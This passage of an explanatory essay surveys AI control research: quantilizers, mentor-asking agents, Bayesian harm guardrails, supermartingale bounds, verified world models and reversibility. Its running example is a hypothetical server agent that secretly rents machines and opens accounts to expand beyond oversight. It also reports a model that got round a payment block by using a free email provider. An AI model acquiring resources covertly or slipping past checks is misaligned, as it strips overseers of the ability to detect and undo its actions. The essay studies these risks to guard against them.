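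The problem is worse when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose that secret renting takes two steps, each harmless by itself, and that an engineer would take each with an independent probability of 1 in 1,000, and so both with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. If the agent quantilizes the steps separately, it may take each with a probability of 1 in 10 and both with a probability of 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times as likely as for the engineer. If it treats the two steps as a single plan, the limit is again 1 in 10,000. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs*, a later extension, works with sequences of decisions and treats the harm as an unknown penalty in the agent's reward function. It includes an efficient way to compute the resulting policy, but it still depends on ordinary behaviour.

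*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simple games in which the stated goal differed from the real one. In one, a simulated robot received points for leaning forward although its designer wanted it to hop. Agents that maximised the stated goal did well on it but badly on the real one, and quantilizers beat them in all three games. However, quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one the theoretical guarantee covered. The abstract's claim that quantilization beat the baselines on these tasks is therefore too favourable.

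A quantilizer also needs a model of what people ordinarily do, which in practice it would have to learn from examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in this approach, using agents trained to earn rewards while staying close to a model that imitates trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has too little data to rule out actions those people would never take, so it gives them some probability, and the agent can exploit this. Suppose no engineer would ever open a secret account, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 in a new situation. A quantilizer with q set to 1 per cent may then open one with a probability of 1 in 10.

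A long horizon makes this failure easier, because an agent can wait for something new to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data would help only extremely slowly, since new events that are simple to describe keep occurring. When they trained a language model this way, it exploited the imitator's uncertainty as predicted, and the results were bad but not catastrophic. In such a system, failing to rule out a behaviour does make it more likely, because the imitator assigns some probability to behaviours it can't rule out and the reward-seeking agent then increases that probability.

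### Asking before doing something new

The imitator could ask for help instead of guessing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this. The agent considers many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. Before each action, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 99 per cent, and looks for the policy whose worst result across those models is best. If every policy might earn nothing, or a human mentor seems likely to do much better, it lets the mentor choose the action.

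Suppose the agent has never rented a machine without permission. One of its models matches the real world exactly, except that all rewards stop forever once the agent does this. The agent cannot have seen evidence against this model, because it has never rented a machine that way. If β is high enough to keep the model under consideration, renting without permission has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent asks for permission or does something else. Extra machines stop being useful to it, which removes the reason for expansion that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

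Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent ever causing such an unprecedented event by its own choice is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability it initially assigns to the special model. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. But if w is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1 per cent requires β to be at least 99.999999 per cent. The agent's models must also include a correct model of the world, which in a realistic setting would take an impossible amount of computation. The mentor can still cause the event, so the result protects people only from events that a trustworthy mentor would avoid.

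*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when an agent can safely ask a mentor for help less and less often as it learns. Standard learning methods only need the average error to approach zero. By that standard, an agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million decisions and 10,000 in its first hundred million is improving, but this is no use if a single mistake can be catastrophic. The paper therefore multiplies together the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and compares the result with the same product for the mentor.

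They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and similar situations call for similar actions, the agent can ask about a shrinking share of its decisions while its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies this idea to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings.

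These guarantees only compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor takes small risks, an agent that matches the mentor will accumulate them too.

### Small risks that pass every check

The company could also leave the agent's goal alone and block any action that is too risky. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this when nobody knows the true risk. It considers different theories of the world, all consistent with the evidence, one of which is correct. Most of the theories may be wrong about an action, but the highest estimate of harm among them can't be lower than the correct theory's. The proposed guardrail blocks an action if any theory with enough support gives a chance of harm above a threshold.

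Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to one as the designer chooses, the highest estimate is never below the true risk of any action at any time. This guarantee lasts forever, but it covers only the estimates, and the risks of the approved actions still add up. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk of death at each of 25 steps would have about a 93 per cent chance of dying. In their experiment, a simple game of 25 steps, agents often died when the threshold was 10 per cent, even with a guardrail that knew the true risks. When the guardrail had to estimate the risks, very cautious versions blocked almost everything, while the least cautious usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50 per cent chance of harm.

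A threshold of one in ten million would keep the server agent's total risk below 0.5 per cent for five years. To limit the risk for an unlimited time, the thresholds would have to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. For example, the company could set a threshold of 0.5 per cent for the first decision and halve it for each later one, which would limit the total risk to 1 per cent. But if every useful action carries a risk of at least one in a billion, the guardrail will block all useful actions from the 24th decision onwards. A slower schedule whose sum is still finite would only delay this.

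AI systems that modify themselves face a similar conflict. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) analyses a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, but the chances of accepting a good one must add up to infinity, or improvement eventually stops. The paper proves that some kinds of gate can't satisfy both conditions. For example, suppose a gate is at most ten times as likely to accept a good change as an unsafe one. If its chances of accepting an unsafe change add up to 1 per cent over all time, the expected number of good changes it accepts is at most 0.1.

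*SGM* (2025) describes a system that accepts a change only when statistical evidence shows an improvement, and that spreads a fixed allowance for error over all future changes. This limits the chance that the system ever accepts a change that doesn't improve its score on a fixed objective. Secret renting counts as an improvement if it raises that score. The allowance must also cover the system's whole life, because if a company starts a new one every year, the permitted risk accumulates like any constant hazard.

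### A limit that does not weaken with time

One kind of limit contains no number of steps at all. Suppose that someone can measure an agent's closeness to catastrophe with a number that is never negative. Suppose also that after any history, the average of its possible next values is no higher than its present value. Mathematicians call such a sequence a non-negative supermartingale. The chance that it ever reaches a level a, however long it runs, is at most

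starting value / a.

This is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Ville's 1939 work. A gambling example shows why it is true. A gambler starts with £1 in a game that is fair or worse, can't go into debt, and stops on reaching £100. No stopping rule can make such a game profitable, so the gambler's average money can't rise above £1. The chance of reaching £100 is therefore at most 1 per cent, because a higher chance would bring the average above £1 from those cases alone. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) describes the same result in terms of many repeated games, only a small fraction of which would ever cross the high level, even if every game lasted forever.

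Suppose that a risk measure for the server agent starts at 1/128, and that a catastrophe happens if it reaches 1. Each year it doubles with a probability of one third and halves with a probability of two thirds. Its average next value is

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

times the present value, so the condition holds. Ville's inequality limits the chance of catastrophe to 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent, over all time, and in this example the chance is exactly that. Catastrophe is always possible, since enough doublings in a row would cause it. It is unlikely because the measure usually drifts away from the danger level.

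A moderate mistake about the odds would greatly change the risk. If the yearly chance of doubling were 40 per cent, the measure would rise by an average of 10 per cent a year, and the chance of catastrophe would be 5.9 per cent. At 50 per cent, catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. The inequality also can't make a dangerous agent safe. If an agent has a constant hazard, catastrophe is certain in the long run, so any measure that satisfies the inequality must start at 1 or higher.

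The lifetime guarantees from Cohen and Hutter and from Bengio and colleagues use the same mathematics. Their supermartingale is 1 divided by the probability that the agent gives to the true theory. If the agent starts by giving the true theory a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that this probability ever falls to 1 in 100,000. A sufficiently cautious agent will therefore probably go on considering the true theory forever. The rules for updating probabilities ensure that this quantity is a supermartingale, so nobody has to confirm it by observing the world. However, the true theory must be among those the agent started with.

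Other applications of the inequality give weaker guarantees than a limit on harm over all time. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes how engineers use it to limit the chance that a controlled system leaves a safe region within a given number of steps, provided that a suitable measure of safety satisfies conditions on its average change. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) uses it for audits in which an auditor makes imaginary bets that a service will fall short of its promised quality. If the service keeps its promise, the auditor's winnings have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. The server company could check its agent every hour for a century without accumulating false alarms, but the checks would not limit the harm from a bad agent.

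### Could it cover an AI that rewrites itself?

Researchers on an online forum discussed how an AI could modify itself a billion times without each change adding its own chance of failure. One approach was for the AI to prove every new version safe. If all the proofs depend on the same axioms, they are sound or unsound together, so a billion of them need not be much less reliable than one. Another participant suggested a supermartingale, in which a chance of moving away from failure would balance every chance of moving towards it.

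A third participant illustrated the suggestion with a civilisation that survives as long as its share of the universe's resources stays above zero. If its expected future share is never below its present one, a civilisation that controls 90 per cent has at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving forever. But this participant objected that the condition mostly restates the problem, since it includes no method for meeting it. The proposer replied that a restatement can suggest methods, such as having an AI take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce its later risks by at least as much.

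Another participant asked the most important question, which was where the basic statistical guarantees would come from, since tests in one context may not apply in the next. To apply the proposal to the server agent, engineers would need a measure that reaches the danger level in every possible catastrophe, including those nobody has imagined. They would have to show that, after any history, the measure's average next value never exceeds its present one, according to the real probabilities and not just the agent's beliefs. Each new version would have to preserve this property, and the agent must have no way to lower the measure without lowering the risk. The proposer only sketched a measure, which would combine the risk to humanity with what the AI knows about the world and people's wishes.

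The requirement about tampering is hard to meet even for Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. As long as the equipment that records harm works correctly, no observation can distinguish the theory that the data show whether harm occurred from the theory that they show whether harm was recorded. A guardrail that uses both theories may prevent the first act of tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

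### Proofs about a model of the world

Proofs of safety are central to "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe it as having three parts. A world model describes how the world may respond to the AI, a safety specification defines which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. The guarantee may be probabilistic, and the world model may include several competing hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question whether the programme can work.

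*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports a working example on a smaller scale. A computer checked every state of a simplified model of a self-improving system to confirm that no action could bypass its safety controls. The developers also broke the model to make sure the checker would detect the faults, and compared records of the real software with the model. The central safety property held in all the releases they reported, but the check was exhaustive only for a model of limited size.

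The main objection to such guarantees is that a proof covers only the model of the world it is based on. Suppose the company proves that its server agent can't open a secret account, because the model assumes that every account needs a payment card and that the bank will block the payment. If a provider starts offering free trials, the first assumption is false and the proof no longer rules out a secret account. Claude Mythos 5 found a similar gap when it couldn't pay for an email address and used a free provider instead.

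A proof can still change how risk accumulates, because all the agent's decisions then depend on the same model. As long as the world doesn't change, the chance of failure over a billion decisions can't exceed the chance that the model was wrong from the beginning. But the chance that the world has changed in a way that invalidates the model grows every year. The company would have to keep checking the model, and the long-term guarantee would be only as reliable as those checks.

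### Being able to undo it

If people can always detect and undo an agent's expansion, losing control is no longer an absorbing state, because they can regain control after each failure. Repeated failures may still do serious damage.

In practice, the company may have only a limited time to respond. Suppose the server agent secretly rents one machine and doubles the number every month, and the company can shut them all down only while there are fewer than 1,024. The company then has time for ten monthly checks. If each check has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the machines, all ten fail in about one attempt in 1,000. If each has a 20 per cent chance, all ten fail in about 11 per cent of attempts. With one attempt a year, the chance of a permanent loss of control within a century is about 9 per cent in the first case and over 99.99 per cent in the second.

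Slowing the agent down gives the company more chances to act. If a spending limit makes the number of machines double every two months instead of every month, the company gets 20 checks, and even the weaker checks together miss only 1.2 per cent of attempts. But at one attempt a year, the chance of a permanent loss within a century is still 69 per cent. Detection and delay reduce the hazard of entering the absorbing state, but only a reliable way back removes that hazard. The way back has to be outside the agent's reach, such as a bank's power to stop payments or backups that are not connected to the network.

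The calculation also assumes that repeated checks are independent. If every check misses the same 1 per cent of expansions, checking more often can't reduce the chance of escape below 1 per cent. Having other agents do the checking helps only if they can detect some of those expansions.

Shutting down machines doesn't undo everything the agent may have done with them. The company can cancel a rental, but it can't make people forget a published secret or recover a copy of the agent that someone has stored offline. Safeguards therefore need to be strictest for irreversible actions like these, even if the agent rarely attempts them. If the company requires a person to approve every irreversible action and leaves the rest to the agent, that person can focus their limited attention on actions where a mistake would be permanent. This works only if someone can recognise an irreversible action beforehand,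 which is difficult when the harm comes from a series of small steps.

A company's own choices can also leave it unable to undo an agent's work. After ten years of relying on the server agent, the company may have no engineers left who can run the website. The agent's off switch still works, and the agent has never resisted it, but the company can no longer use it without putting the website at risk.
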